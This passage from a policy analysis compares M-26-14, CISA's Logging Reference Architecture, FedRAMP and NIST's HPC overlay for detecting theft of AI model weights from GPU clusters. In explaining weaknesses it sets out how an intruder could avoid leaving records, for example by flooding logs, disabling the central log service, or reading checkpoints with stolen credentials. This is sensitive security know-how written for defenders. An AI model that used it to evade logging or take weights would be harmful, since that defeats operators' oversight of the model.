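Two months after the alert, GAO still counted the State Department at EL0. That rating covered every system in the department, but catching this intruder took only one well-chosen log and an analyst who had thought about how to use it. The case is evidence that a low tier was a poor guide to whether an agency could catch a particular intruder.

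Logs were also missing in the same intrusion. The group forged logins with a signing key it had stolen from Microsoft, and Microsoft reported that, because of its log retention policies, it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that examined the intrusion, concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. The key dated from 2016, so the theft could have happened years before anyone looked for it. The owner of stolen model weights could also be unable to determine how or when they were copied if the records no longer existed.

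### What M-26-14 requires

Vought credits the 2021 memorandum, M-21-31, with improving agencies' basic capabilities, but says OMB rescinded it because some of its requirements proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. He gives the example of "retention of vast quantities of logging data without clear utility". The replacement tells agencies to set priorities according to risk.

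M-26-14 organizes logging around the two purposes from the first section, continuous event monitoring (CEM) and threat hunting, investigation, response and forensics (THIRF). For THIRF, agencies need enough storage and the ability to combine logs from many sources so that investigators can map what an attacker did. The memorandum applies both purposes to every system in scope, including internet-connected devices such as cameras and the industrial equipment that runs buildings and plants. An AI cluster's power and cooling controls would therefore be in scope if they are part of the agency's system.

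In place of the 2021 catalog, M-26-14 lists eleven activities that an agency's logs must support at a minimum:

- determining which identity performed an operation, in applications and on systems;
- determining source and destination network addresses, with protocols, ports and details of the session;
- identifying which files, resources or data somebody accessed, modified or destroyed;
- identifying actions that change privilege levels;
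- identifying changes to infrastructure, such as adding, removing or modifying a device;
- monitoring suspicious activity that security tools have flagged;
- monitoring, detecting and hunting for known indicators of compromise, such as an address that attackers have used before;
- monitoring, detecting and hunting for anomalous behavior by systems or users;
- determining how much data an incident affected, and of what types;
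- determining how an attacker got in and moved between systems;
- generating automated alerts for all of the above.

The list is short, but for model weights it is stricter than the audit controls in one important way. AU-2 lets an agency choose not to log successful file reads, while M-26-14 requires logs that identify the items accessed and let investigators establish how much data an incident affected. An agency could hardly meet either requirement without recording successful reads. The listed activities also cover job schedulers and parallel file systems, though the list doesn't name them. If only the scheduler's records show whose job was running on a node, the agency needs those records to determine the identity behind the operation.

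The other minimum requirements concern storage, access and time. Logs must be searchable for six months after creation and retrievable for a year. Analysts can run detections on searchable data without preparing it. Retrievable data may need another step first, such as a move from an archive into an analysis tool. The year starts when the record is created, so it includes the six searchable months, whereas the 2021 rules required 18 months of cold storage in addition to 12 months of active storage.

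Under M-26-14, agencies may leave logs where they are as long as the top-level SOC can readily use them. Time stamps must be consistently accurate, and clocks must follow a traceable source that the agency designates. M-21-31 specified time stamps to the millisecond and a GPS master clock as the reference. M-26-14 sets no precision, so agencies again decide the tolerance on a cluster.

M-26-14 also still requires agencies to share logs with investigators. After a known or suspected compromise, an agency must give its logs to CISA and the FBI on request, to the extent the law allows and, as far as practicable, within the time they ask for. The 2021 rules let CISA and the FBI set the deadline, which could mean near real-time access.

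### The maturity table

M-26-14 scores each information system from Level 0 to Level 4 on each of five elements. A system that does not meet the Level 1 requirement for an element is at Level 0 on that element.

| Element | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory visibility: share of the system's assets in a central inventory | 70% | 80%, updated daily | 90%, updated daily | 95%, updated daily |
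| Collection coverage: share of inventoried assets whose required logs are searchable and retrievable | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Collection operations: share of the minimum logging requirements that produce actionable alerts | Under 50% | 50–70%, with detections tuned periodically | At least 70%, tuned routinely | At least 95%, tuned with advanced techniques such as machine learning |
| Data retention | Retrievable for 6 months | Retrievable for 12 months | Searchable for 3 months, retrievable for 12 | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 |
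| Log management | Stored | Encrypted in storage | Encrypted in storage and in transit, regularly hashed | Encrypted, with access granted only when needed, regular review of permissions and two approvals before retiring logs |

A system's overall level is the level of its weakest element. A cluster at Level 4 on everything except inventory would be at Level 1 overall if its inventory listed only 75% of its assets.

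The 2026 memorandum keeps the all-or-nothing principle of 2021 but applies it to each system instead of the whole agency. Agencies now report the percentage of their systems at each level, so an agency that had met 98% of the requirements could report something close to that figure. A neglected system lowers the percentage slightly and doesn't affect the scores of the others.

Collection coverage counts only the assets in the inventory, so the two coverage percentages multiply. A Level 3 system needs 90% of its assets in the inventory and usable logs from 90% of those, or 81% of the total. At Level 1 the product is 35%, so a system could meet both thresholds without usable logs from nearly two thirds of its assets.

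The 2026 rules delay encryption in transit and regular hashing until Level 3, whereas the 2021 rules included them in EL1, the lowest passing tier. Until a system reaches Level 3, it can meet its targets with logs that nobody could prove to be unaltered, unless another rule applies, such as AU-9(3) on high-impact systems.

The table also conflicts with the same memorandum's minimum requirement of six months of searchable logs. Level 3, the highest level with a deadline, requires three months. Only Level 4 matches the minimum, and M-26-14 sets no date for reaching it. Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, a post for the federal technology contractor Swish, advises agencies to design for six months, because a system at Level 3 could satisfy the scoring but still breach the memorandum. That is the safer reading, since the memorandum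 presents the six months as a minimum and the levels as a measure of progress. But agencies report their maturity levels, so an agency short of money would have a reason to stop at three months.

The alert requirements conflict in the same way. The eleventh activity calls for automated alerts for all of the other ten, but Level 3 requires them for only 70% of the minimum requirements and Level 4 for 95%. Level 1 sets no lower limit, only a range of under 50%.

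### The Logging Reference Architecture and the deadlines

M-26-14 gave CISA 90 days to write the LRA, and CISA published it on the deadline, August 20, 2026. Agencies must follow the LRA, which guides their design decisions but does not prescribe products. Barmettler reports that it starts from the results an agency needs and works back to the data, how the data should move, the controls that protect it, and how to check that it all works.

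The LRA's question for threat hunting, for instance, is whether analysts can search and correlate detailed records from different sources using consistent identifiers. For forensics, the question is whether investigators can reconstruct the full sequence of events from records reliable enough to serve as evidence. Agencies should also compare their monitoring with published catalogs of attackers' techniques, such as MITRE ATT&CK, and state in their plans how quickly records must arrive.

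The LRA repeatedly warns that a connected log source may still be useless. According to Help Net Security, records may arrive too late, lack important details, have unreliable time stamps or have been reduced to summaries that are inadequate for an investigation. This is a risk on clusters, where thousands of nodes can produce so much data that administrators are tempted to keep only averages. An hourly average of a node's network traffic might conceal a short, large transfer to an unfamiliar address.

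The LRA also discourages agencies from sending every log to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, the software a SOC uses to search logs and raise alerts, and treating that copy as the master record. This design is common but expensive, because costs grow with log volume, and if the SIEM alters or trims records as it loads them, no original remains. CISA prefers that agencies collect from each source in whatever way suits that source, then pass the records through shared processing. It distinguishes logs that must be searchable from those that need only be retrievable, and adds a category of immutable logs, which cannot be changed and are kept as evidence.

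For systems that run AI models, the LRA advises agencies to log user prompts, system prompts (standing instructions to the model), the model's outputs, the decisions and actions of AI agents, and where the model came from (its lineage). The purpose is to distinguish normal use from attempts to manipulate the model or get around its safeguards. These records would help an agency whose cluster serves a model to its staff, but they would not show an administrator copying the weights from storage, because the copying does not involve a prompt.

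When agencies use AI to analyze logs, the LRA treats the AI's output as derived data. An AI summary of an intrusion must remain traceable to the original records, and a person should review any action with serious operational, legal or privacy consequences.

The publication date set the deadlines for the agencies:

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| November 18, 2026 | Submit an Agency Logging Plan to OMB and CISA |
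| December 18, 2026 | Reach at least Level 1 on all five elements |
| February 16, 2027 | Reach at least Level 2 on all five elements |
| July 6, 2027 | Reach at least Level 3 on all five elements |

The plan must describe how the agency will meet the minimum requirements and any additional logging it will do. CISA provides a template (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*). According to Barmettler, under the LRA's checklist the plan should be detailed enough that a team could build the logging system from it without guessing at major design decisions. That is a lot to write in 90 days, particularly for an agency that does not yet know what it collects.

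By early December 2026 there seemed to be no public account of how many plans had arrived on time or what they contained, which is unsurprising because a list of an agency's logging gaps would help an attacker. The fullest public information on logging under the 2021 rules came from a GAO audit more than two years after OMB issued them, and the new plans may remain unpublished for about as long.

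The later dates could also move. CISA has to re-evaluate the LRA at least once a year, and each updated version gives agencies 30 days to revise their plans, 60 days to reach Level 2 and 120 days to reach Level 3. Under a literal reading, an update in January 2027 would require agencies to reach Level 3 by May, two months ahead of the original schedule.

### Whether the change was worth it

Cost is the best-supported argument for the change. The agency that would have had to collect 70 terabytes a day would have needed about 64 petabytes of storage to keep that volume for 30 months, including about 26 petabytes of active storage. Under M-26-14, it would need about 26 petabytes in total for the same daily volume, and only about 13 would have to be searchable. That would cut total storage by 60% and the most expensive kind by half, even if the agency kept every log source. These figures ignore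 compression, which would reduce all of these amounts.

Agencies blamed old systems and a lack of staff as well as storage, and a shorter retention period does not make an old system produce better logs. M-26-14 gives agencies 320 days from the LRA's publication to reach Level 3. Agencies struggled to reach EL3 in two years, so many could plausibly miss the new deadlines too, even with lower requirements.

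The evidence that agencies were storing data nobody used is thinner, and is most persuasive for packet capture. Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) explained that agencies were unlikely to detect a breach within the 72 hours they had to keep the traffic, so its value to investigators did not always justify the cost. Vought gives no figures on how often investigators needed ordinary logs from the second or third year. They probably needed them rarely, but a record that matters once in ten years may still be worth keeping if it is the only evidence of a serious theft.

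With the fixed list gone, Splunk, which sells log analysis software, tells customers that they may drop low-value sources if they can prove that they still meet the CEM and THIRF objectives. This is sensible for sources such as the spam-filter dictionary, but the collection coverage score counts only the logs that an agency's own plan requires. An agency with an undemanding plan can therefore reach 90% more easily, and two agencies with the same score may collect quite different logs. The eleven activities limit this, and OMB and CISA receive the plans, but M-26-14 does not explicitly empower either to reject one.

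AI clusters lose less than most systems from the move away from the 2021 list, which never mentioned their schedulers, parallel file systems or GPUs. An agency could have met every Linux requirement on it while recording little about who used the cluster and for what. The outcome-based activities at least cover the right questions, but the quality of the answers depends on whether the people writing the plan understand how a cluster works, because the memorandum contains nothing to guide them if they don't.

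The shorter retention period is harder to defend for model weights. M-26-14 warns that automation and AI can help attackers keep their access "undetected over a substantial period of time", but it cuts the minimum from 30 months to 12. In the SolarWinds attack, agencies began installing the malicious update about nine months before it was exposed, so 12 months of logs would have been just enough, although records of the first three months would no longer have been searchable. The intrusion into SolarWinds' own network began 15 months before the discovery, so the earliest records there would have been lost. An owner of stolen weights might discover the theft even later, when a competitor's model began to behave suspiciously like its own.

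Agencies may keep logs for longer than the minimum, and M-26-14 asks CISA to recommend practices that go further. The memorandum also leaves records schedules in force, so an agency whose schedule still uses the 30-month period from the 2021 rules must keep its logs that long until the schedule changes.

Keeping logs for 30 months was expensive because agencies had to keep all of them. A narrower rule, such as one covering only reads of weight files, would cost very little. Another agency told GAO that it collects over 13 billion log entries a day, or almost 15 terabytes, which is a little over a kilobyte per entry. If a cluster recorded a million reads of weight files a day at the same size per entry, 30 months of records would take up about one terabyte, which fits on a single drive.

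## FedRAMP logging requirements for cloud services

Agencies often rent computing power from a commercial cloud instead of buying a cluster. The provider then runs much of the hardware and holds many of the audit records, and the agency can inspect little of either. FedRAMP partly addresses this by having an independent assessor examine the provider, so that every agency can rely on the results. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls* describes the program as FISMA applied to commercial cloud services. Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in December 2022, and any cloud service that handles federal information for an executive agency must be certified.

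FedRAMP offers two types of certification. The older type, Rev. 5, is named after the fifth revision of SP 800-53. The provider describes how it meets each control in a baseline, and the assessor checks the description against the system. The newer type, 20x, began in 2025 and is based on outcomes, which are mostly checked automatically. The Consolidated Rules for 2026 (CR26) now govern both types. They rename the low, moderate and high baselines Classes B, C and D, according to a comparison on the legal news site Mondaq, and add a lighter Class A.

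At the moderate level (Class C), FedRAMP Rev. 5 requires the same 16 audit controls and enhancements as NIST's moderate baseline. At the high level (Class D), it requires 27, two more than NIST's high baseline. The two additions are AU-6(4), on central review, and AU-6(7), which requires the provider to specify what each role or user may do when reviewing audit records.

### The fixed values in the Rev. 5 baselines

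Until 2026, FedRAMP set most of the values that NIST leaves open. The table gives the main audit values from FedRAMP's template for high-impact services, which also marks the controls that applied at the moderate level.

| Control | Value in the high baseline | Control also applied at moderate |
|---|---|---|
| AU-2: events the system can log | Successful and failed logons, account management, object access, policy changes, privileged functions, process tracking and system events, with a longer list for web applications | Yes |
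| AU-2: review of the event list | Every year and when the threat changes | Yes |
| AU-3(1): additional fields | Session length, bytes sent and received, the person behind a group account, full text of privileged commands and others | Yes |
| AU-5: response to a logging failure | Overwrite the oldest record | Yes |
| AU-5(1): storage warning | At 75% of capacity, or a month before expected trouble | No |
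| AU-6: log review | At least weekly | Yes |
| AU-8: time stamps | Precise to one second | Yes |
| AU-9(2): copying logs to a separate system | At least weekly | No |
| AU-11: retention | A period that complies with M-21-31, with at least 90 days online | Yes |

Both baselines required AU-9 and AU-9(4) for log protection. The high baseline added AU-9(3) and required its cryptography to be federally validated.

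Some of these values were weak. A provider could comply by copying its logs to a separate system once a week, which would give an intruder up to seven days to delete the only copy. Overwriting the oldest records also lets an intruder erase evidence by flooding the log with new events. The event list covered only what the system had to be *able* to log, so a storage service could meet AU-2 with logging of successful file reads switched off.

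The value for AU-3(1) was much more useful, because a record of bytes sent would show that someone had copied a large model even if the login looked normal.

### Retention after M-21-31

Read literally, the retention value required providers to keep most logs for 30 months because it cited M-21-31. The less strict notes beneath it required 90 days of online storage, then offline storage for as long as National Archives rules demanded, and only encouraged providers to align with M-21-31 "where possible". The copy of the moderate baseline in Cloudaware's *AU-11 Audit Record Retention (L)(M)(H)* has the same wording.

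Guidance from FedRAMP (2023) largely explains the mismatch. After consulting OMB, the program concluded that M-21-31 did not apply directly to a cloud provider's service unless the provider was itself a government system. Other providers had to help their agency customers comply. Under a different version of the control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AU-11 Audit Record Retention*, a provider can do this by letting agencies export their event logs or by storing the logs for them. That version also calls for an automatic update if OMB rescinds M-21-31, which the FedRAMP template does not.

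In April 2026, a month before the rescission, FedRAMP proposed changes to several control families but not the audit family. But in June, FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) announced that CR26 would remove the vast majority of the fixed values and nearly all of the program's extra guidance. The notice does not mention either logging memorandum, so FedRAMP seems to have dropped the reference to M-21-31 as part of these broader cuts.

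FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* still sets values for only two controls in the audit family, AU-10 and AU-12. AU-10, which applies only at Class D, must cover actions such as adding, changing, deleting, approving or sending data. AU-12 must cover every system and network component where audit capability is "deployed/available". This is useful for GPU clusters because a provider could not leave out the management controllers, which can usually produce logs.

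FedRAMP gives two reasons for dropping the rest of its required values. The values pushed providers to build special government versions of their products, and almost no provider tried to exceed the minimums. If a rule required a task every 30 days, providers promised to do it every 30 days even when their commercial service did it daily. Providers must now record the values they use, and FedRAMP and the agencies can review them.

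The second reason is plausible, though the notice gives no figures. It applies well to weekly log review, since a provider with a modern security operations center probably reviews its logs continuously. It is less convincing for retention, because storage costs give providers a reason to keep logs for a short time. FedRAMP has removed the byte counts and the 90-day minimum along with the weaker values, so agencies will have to notice if a provider specifies only 30 days of retention.

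FedRAMP does not appear to have published guidance on M-26-14 like its 2023 guidance on M-21-31. If the reasoning in the 2023 guidance still holds, M-26-14 binds the agency, which must meet the memorandum's retention minimums however long the provider keeps logs. The agency can export the logs before the provider deletes them or negotiate a longer retention period. One existing contract clause, the Department of Transportation's *1252.239-80 Audit Record Retention for Cloud Service Providers* (2022), requires contractors to support federal rules on managing electronic records.

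The old values will be phased out gradually. New applicants for Rev. 5 must follow CR26 from January 1, 2027. According to FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), services that are already certified change over at their first independent assessment started after that date; the earlier wording was "completed". Since these assessments are annual, some providers will spend much of 2027 under a retention value that refers to a rescinded memorandum.

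### FedRAMP 20x and its indicators

20x replaces most control descriptions with key security indicators, which are short statements of an outcome that the provider must achieve. FedRAMP's *Monitoring, Logging, and Auditing* (2026) lists five on this subject:

- Logging Event Types: the provider keeps a list of the resources and event types it will log, monitor and audit, and keeps checking that this happens.
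- Operating SIEM Capability: a SIEM or similar system provides central, tamper-resistant logging.
- Reviewing Logs: the provider persistently reviews and audits its logs.
- Evaluating Configurations: the provider persistently evaluates and tests how its machines are configured.
- Authorizing Log Access: staff get access to log data only when they need it. This indicator is optional.

None of these five indicators sets a numeric requirement. The SIEM indicator, for instance, is mapped to AU-11 but sets no retention period. FedRAMP launched the indicators in June 2026 without mapping any of them to AU-9(2), AU-9(3) or AU-9(4), the enhancements that keep logs on a separate system, protect them with cryptography and limit who manages them. The term "tamper-resistant" might cover all three, but a provider could argue that it requires less.

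20x is stricter about evidence. Under the certification rules from FedRAMP (2026), a Class C provider must have at least two automated methods of verifying each indicator, a Class D provider must have at least four, and a Class B provider should have one. For the event list, one method might be a script that compares the list with each server's logging settings. Another might generate a harmless test event on every server and check that it reaches the SIEM.

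The June rules also required a history of check results, covering at least 6 months at Class C and 18 months at Class D. In October FedRAMP merged this requirement into another rule on metrics. The history is separate from the audit records, so a provider could show 18 months of passing checks on its logging even if it had deleted most of the logs.

Class A requires much less. A provider can qualify by having a recent assessment under another framework, such as SOC 2 Type II (a common commercial audit), and meeting a short list of FedRAMP rules. Only one indicator on that list concerns logging, and it requires the provider to log and monitor modifications to its service (FedRAMP, *Key Security Indicators*, 2026). For an agency that stores model weights, a Class A certification is therefore not evidence that the provider records who reads files.

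FedRAMP now prefers the 20x route. CR26 has applied to new 20x certifications since July 4, 2026, and FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev. 5 certifications on June 11, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP has not fixed an end date for existing Rev. 5 certifications but expects it to be no later than 2029.

### One requirement under both routes

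The choice of events to log shows the difference most clearly.

| | Rev. 5, old values | Rev. 5 under CR26 | 20x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | AU-2 | AU-2 | Logging Event Types |
| Who chooses the events | FedRAMP lists what the system must be able to log, and the provider picks what it logs continually | The provider | The provider |
| Review of the list | Every year and when the threat changes | As often as the provider decides | Persistently |
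| Written reason for the choice | Required | Required | Not part of the indicator |
| Main evidence | Written description and an assessor's tests | Written description and an assessor's tests | At least two automated methods at Class C, four at Class D |

A daily automated check under 20x would find servers that had stopped sending logs. Under Rev. 5, the provider's continuous monitoring might catch the fault, but the next control assessment could be months away.

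If the servers work correctly but the provider's list of events to log omits successful file reads, every automated check would still pass, because each one compares the system with the list. Rev. 5 at least requires AU-2's written rationale, which an assessor can dispute. For model weights, an incomplete list is worse than a broken log feed because it can go unnoticed for years.

### What a certification covers when an agency rents GPUs

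A FedRAMP certification covers a defined part of a provider's business. Under the older approach, the provider drew an authorization boundary around the components the assessor would examine. CR26 replaces this with a minimum assessment scope, which includes the resources that handle federal information or could affect its security. For rented GPU servers, the scope should include the physical machines, their management controllers, the network, and the provider's control plane, which is the software customers use to create and configure what they rent.

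Neither the Rev. 5 control lists nor the 20x indicators mention GPUs, so whether a GPU service has a moderate or high certification depends on what the provider submitted. CR26 also allows resources within one offering to have different security categories, based on the information they handle. An agency planning a training run would therefore need to separately check at least the GPU instances (rented servers or shares of servers), any managed training service, and the high-speed storage. If the storage is outside the scope, each checkpoint leaves the certified environment when the job writes it.

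Two new documents should make this easier to check. The Certification Package Overview describes the offering and its boundary, and the Secure Configuration Guide explains what the customer must do. The guide replaces the customer responsibility matrix, a spreadsheet that divided the controls between provider and customer one by one. Providers can now explain the division in their own way, which may be clearer but will make it harder to compare providers.

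### How provider and agency divide the logging

Cloud.gov, a General Services Administration platform on which agencies run their own applications, has a FedRAMP Moderate authorization. According to its documentation page *Application Incident Response & Contingency Planning*, an agency that uses the platform inherits more than 60% of the SP 800-53 controls, meaning it relies on the platform's work for them instead of doing its own.

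*OMB M-21-31 Logging Compliance*, another Cloud.gov page, describes the logging duties. The platform collects customers' logs in a central, encrypted store and records the time, network addresses, user's identity, action, response code and service name. It also supports exporting logs to CISA and law enforcement. The agency must make its applications write structured logs with the required fields, and must set up forwarding if it wants the records in its own SIEM. On the 2021 scale, the platform offered EL1 from the start, but agencies had to do their own work to reach EL2 or EL3.

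The page is still based on the rescinded memorandum, M-21-31. Cloud.gov is also a government system, so under FedRAMP's 2023 reasoning M-21-31 applied to it directly, and M-26-14 presumably does too. A commercial provider may offer its customers less.

The same division appears on rented GPUs, although Cloud.gov hosts applications and is otherwise a poor model for a training cluster. Suppose an agency rented the example cluster, ran its own scheduler and operating systems, and used provider-managed storage. The provider would run the 1,000 management controllers, 1,000 data processing units, 150 switches and 40 storage servers, or 2,190 of the 3,200 devices. The agency would run the other 1,010, which are the GPU servers' operating systems and the login and management nodes.

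The agency's 1,010 devices would record who logged in, who submitted each job and which commands they ran. The provider's devices would record who reset a server through its management controller and, on managed storage, which account read a checkpoint. The agency needs those read records to comply with M-26-14, so it depends on the provider to create them and hand them over.

With a managed training service, the provider also runs the scheduler and the nodes. The agency has fewer systems to log, but must rely on the provider to link each job to a person.

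### How good a floor FedRAMP is

One argument for using FedRAMP as a minimum standard for AI clusters is that it requires several controls that NIST leaves out of all its baselines. Rev. 5 at Classes C and D requires the provider to analyze outbound traffic for covert exfiltration (SI-4(18)), run red team exercises (CA-8(2)) and synchronize its clocks (SC-45). Class D also requires the provider to prevent exfiltration (SC-7(10)). These controls address the theft of model weights much more directly than the audit family does.

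Certification also covers systems that a customer cannot audit, such as the provider's management network. A dishonest employee of the provider could use that network to reach the customer's servers, and the customer cannot log in to it to see whether the controllers keep records. An independent assessment is imperfect evidence about such an employee, but the customer is unlikely to get better evidence.

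The opposing view is that FedRAMP certifies the provider's control plane and covers little of what happens in the customer's training jobs. If someone steals an engineer's credentials, logs in to the agency's login node and copies a checkpoint, all of the provider's systems may have worked as certified. The provider might detect the transfer by analyzing outbound traffic, but it does not know which transfers the customer intended, and moving large models is normal on such a cluster.

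The second view is right about the most likely thefts, which probably begin with a customer's account. FedRAMP is a reasonable minimum for the part of the cluster that the provider runs, more so at Class C or D than at lower classes. For the rest, an agency must still comply with M-26-14, but a private laboratory renting the same servers does not have to.

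## NIST's logging guidance for high-performance computing

NIST gives advice specific to supercomputers in SP 800-234, an overlay, meaning a published adjustment of a baseline for one kind of system. The SP 800-53 baselines and the FedRAMP certifications contain no such advice. NIST's release notice of May 4, 2026, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, lists training AI models among the uses of the machines the overlay covers and gives protecting those models as one reason to secure the machines.

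Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), who wrote the overlay, work at NIST and at organizations that run supercomputers, including Los Alamos, Sandia and Argonne national laboratories, NASA and several universities. This may explain the overlay's strong emphasis on performance. The overlay starts from NIST's moderate baseline and tailors 60 controls. The details here come from the public draft of May 2025, which has the same title (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025). The final version's abstract gives the same baseline and number of tailored controls.

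The draft has 288 controls, 287 from the moderate baseline plus AC-10, which limits how many sessions an account may have open at once. Tailored controls include supplemental guidance on how to apply them, background discussion, or both.

The logging group has six controls: AC-6(9) on privileged functions, AU-2 on choosing events, AU-3 on the content of records, AU-4 on storage capacity, AU-5 on logging failures, and AU-11 on retention. Only AU-2 has supplemental guidance. The other five have discussion alone, so an assessor would test the same requirements as on an office network.

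The draft leaves the other 11 audit controls in the moderate baseline unchanged. They are AU-1, AU-3(1), AU-6 and its two enhancements, AU-7 and its enhancement, AU-8, AU-9, AU-9(4) and AU-12. This does little harm for most of them, but the draft should have included some advice on AU-9, which covers protecting logs. Its logging group does not address the risk that an administrator of one compute node can also reach the log server.

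### Removing duplicates and logging less

Under AU-2, the draft advises operators to check for duplicate logging. It also allows them to consider logging fewer types of events to keep the system fast, where the risk is tolerable.

Parallel work causes much of the duplication. Suppose an engineer starts a training job on 500 of the example cluster's 1,000 GPU servers. Each server may record that the engineer's account opened a session, so one action can produce 500 nearly identical records. One scheduler entry is enough to show who submitted the job and which servers it received. If the job also makes each server log a routine message every second, the servers add 43.2 million records a day that few people will read.

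Operators can safely merge a job's session records if they keep the list of compute nodes where the sessions opened. The draft's guidance on account management, AC-2, lets users reach only the nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them. If a job was assigned 500 nodes, a session on a 501st would be a sign of an intruder or a fault, and a merged record showing only that the job had started would hide it.

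Dropping a type of event is riskier, because the information may not be recorded anywhere else. The draft does not define a tolerable risk, but it warns in its discussion of AC-6(9) that cutting records of privileged functions may be more dangerous than summarizing or discarding other events. An operator short of storage should therefore cut routine messages before records of administrators' commands.

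Civilian agencies have less freedom than the draft suggests. If they drop some logs, the rest must still support the eleven activities in M-26-14. For AU-11, the draft encourages different retention periods according to how sensitive and useful the logs are. An agency can keep records of weight-file reads for five years and everything else for one, but it must keep the logs the memorandum requires for at least 12 months. A private laboratory can follow the draft's advice without either limit.

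### When the central log service fails

In its discussion of AU-4, NIST recommends central logging and warns that log volume on high-performance computing systems can grow rapidly and unexpectedly. Operators should plan for this growth when they buy the system, because log storage added later has to compete with additional GPUs for funding.

Central logging also creates a single point of failure, which the draft discusses under AU-5. The discussion focuses mainly on diskless nodes, which have no drive and typically load their operating system over the network into memory at each start. If the central log service stops, a diskless node can hold unsent audit records only in memory. It loses records when that space fills, and a restart erases any it still holds. A node with a drive can write the records to disk and send them once the service returns.

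Guo and colleagues also warn that an overflowing log system could cause cascading failures, though they do not describe one. In one plausible case, a node's software waits for the log service to accept each entry. If the service stalls, the node stalls too, which stops any training job that depends on it.

An intruder could exploit this weakness by disabling the log service before moving onto the compute nodes, whose records would not survive for long. The draft says that operators must receive early warning and respond quickly, but it does not add the two enhancements that would enforce this. AU-5(1), the warning when storage is filling up, and AU-5(2), the real-time alert, remain in the high baseline only. Any operator with diskless nodes should probably adopt both. A second log server would also help, as would a rule that the scheduler starts no new jobs while logging is down. That rule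 would disrupt far less work than shutting the cluster down, because running jobs could continue.

### Which zones come first

The draft's most important advice for AI clusters is how to prioritize the four zones of a supercomputer, both in choosing which events to log and in deciding how much detail each record contains. Its discussion of AU-2 places the data storage and computing zones together at a lower priority, while its discussion of AU-3 seems to put computing last.

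| Priority | Zone | Where model weights may be |
|---|---|---|
| First | Management | Normally nowhere in the zone |
| Second | Access | In transit, when a model enters or leaves the cluster |
| Third | Data storage | In checkpoints and finished models |
| Last | Computing | In GPU memory, and sometimes on the nodes' own drives |

This order makes sense because administrators in the management zone can reach every other zone, so a missing record there could hide activity anywhere in the cluster. Detailed logging also requires few resources in the first two zones, since the example cluster has only 10 login and management nodes, compared with 1,000 GPU servers and 40 storage servers. A training run can involve a very large number of file operations, and recording every one could slow the run.

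However, the weights are mostly in the two zones the draft ranks lowest. A thief with an engineer's stolen credentials could log in to a login node, read a checkpoint through the file system and send it out through a data transfer node. The thief would need no administrator rights and might never submit a job, so the management zone might record nothing unusual. The access zone would record the login and perhaps a large transfer. Only the storage system's records would show which file the thief read, and the draft ranks those third.

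Other parts of the draft make the storage records more important. It recommends multi-factor authentication to enter the system but lets users then connect between nodes without it, as long as they keep the same identity. Users normally reach files through software on the node they are working on and cannot log in to the storage servers, and the draft says they should need no further authorization once inside. Someone stealing files from a node would therefore leave no second login for investigators to find. The draft also accepts that regular integrity checks of an entire parallel file system are infeasible and that periodic malware scans often are too, so the storage zone has little other monitoring to make up for thin logs.

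Network monitoring in the access zone helps, but the draft's SI-4 guidance notes that the large, fast flows there can overwhelm ordinary enterprise monitoring tools. Its guidance on AC-4, which governs information flows, suggests inspecting a copy of the traffic so that the original isn't slowed. However, software that examines a copy can only raise an alert, and a checkpoint may already have left the cluster by the time an analyst responds.

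The draft advises operators to allocate storage and performance "according to the risks that need to be managed through logging", so an operator whose main risk is the theft of weights could reasonably move the storage zone to second place or higher. The argument about volume is also much weaker for weights than for files in general, because records of weight-file reads alone would take up very little storage. The draft would serve AI clusters better if it ranked the data as well as the zones. Its introduction names AI models as something to protect, but the text of the logging group does not mention models or checkpoints.

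### What an operator may add

The overlay is a starting point, and its guidance on PL-11, the tailoring control, lets organizations change it further to suit their requirements. Guo and colleagues say that a system shared by separate tenants may need its own overlay, which could apply to a cluster where several companies or agencies train models at the same time.

A federal cluster rated high-impact must start from the high baseline, which has nine more audit controls and enhancements than the moderate one. The overlay's advice is still useful for such a cluster, but it does not discuss those nine. Of these, the most useful against the weaknesses above are AU-9(2), on separate log storage; AU-12(1), on a system-wide audit trail; and AU-12(3), on changing what components log. A private laboratory could voluntarily add the same controls, along with SI-4(18), on covert exfiltration.

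The draft says that encrypting traffic inside the cluster may not be practical at present and offers private networks as an alternative. Its example is the messages that parallel jobs exchange, which are sensitive to delay. Log traffic is far smaller and can usually tolerate encryption. An agency that also sent its logs unencrypted would not meet Level 3 of M-26-14's scale, which requires encryption in transit.

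### The rescinded memorandum behind the order

The draft bases its order of priority on M-21-31 and on CISA's 2022 guide to that memorandum. It probably cites the memorandum because OMB had instructed the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, to incorporate the 2021 logging requirements into SP 800-92 and other relevant publications.

CISA wrote its guide before NIST published the final four-zone model in 2024, and the 2021 catalog did not mention parallel file systems or schedulers. The overlay team therefore probably ranked the zones itself, adapting advice meant for ordinary agency networks. An operator who reads "following the CISA guidance" might instead assume that CISA had studied supercomputers and judged their storage to be a low priority.

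NIST accepted public comments on the draft until August 4, 2025, according to its *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* page, and released the final version on May 4, 2026. OMB rescinded M-21-31 on May 22, too late for the final version to take the change into account. The abstract mentions neither M-21-31 nor its replacement, M-26-14. Any reference to M-21-31 in the overlay is out of date, and agencies should use M-26-14 and CISA's Logging Reference Architecture instead.

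The advice to put administrators' actions first still holds, because the reasons for it do not depend on the old memorandum. The low priority for storage is harder to justify, because M-26-14 requires logs that identify which items somebody accessed, modified or destroyed, and it makes no exception for any part of a system. Vought also directs CISA to emphasize high-value assets and high-impact systems in its guidance on priorities. That instruction concerns priorities among whole systems, but applying the same principle inside a cluster would put the servers that hold valuable weights near the top.

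For civilian agencies, M-26-14 largely overrides the draft's order where the two conflict. The order has more influence on clusters the memorandum doesn't cover, such as those of private laboratories that adopt the overlay voluntarily. Some of these clusters hold the most valuable model weights.

### The planned overlays for AI systems

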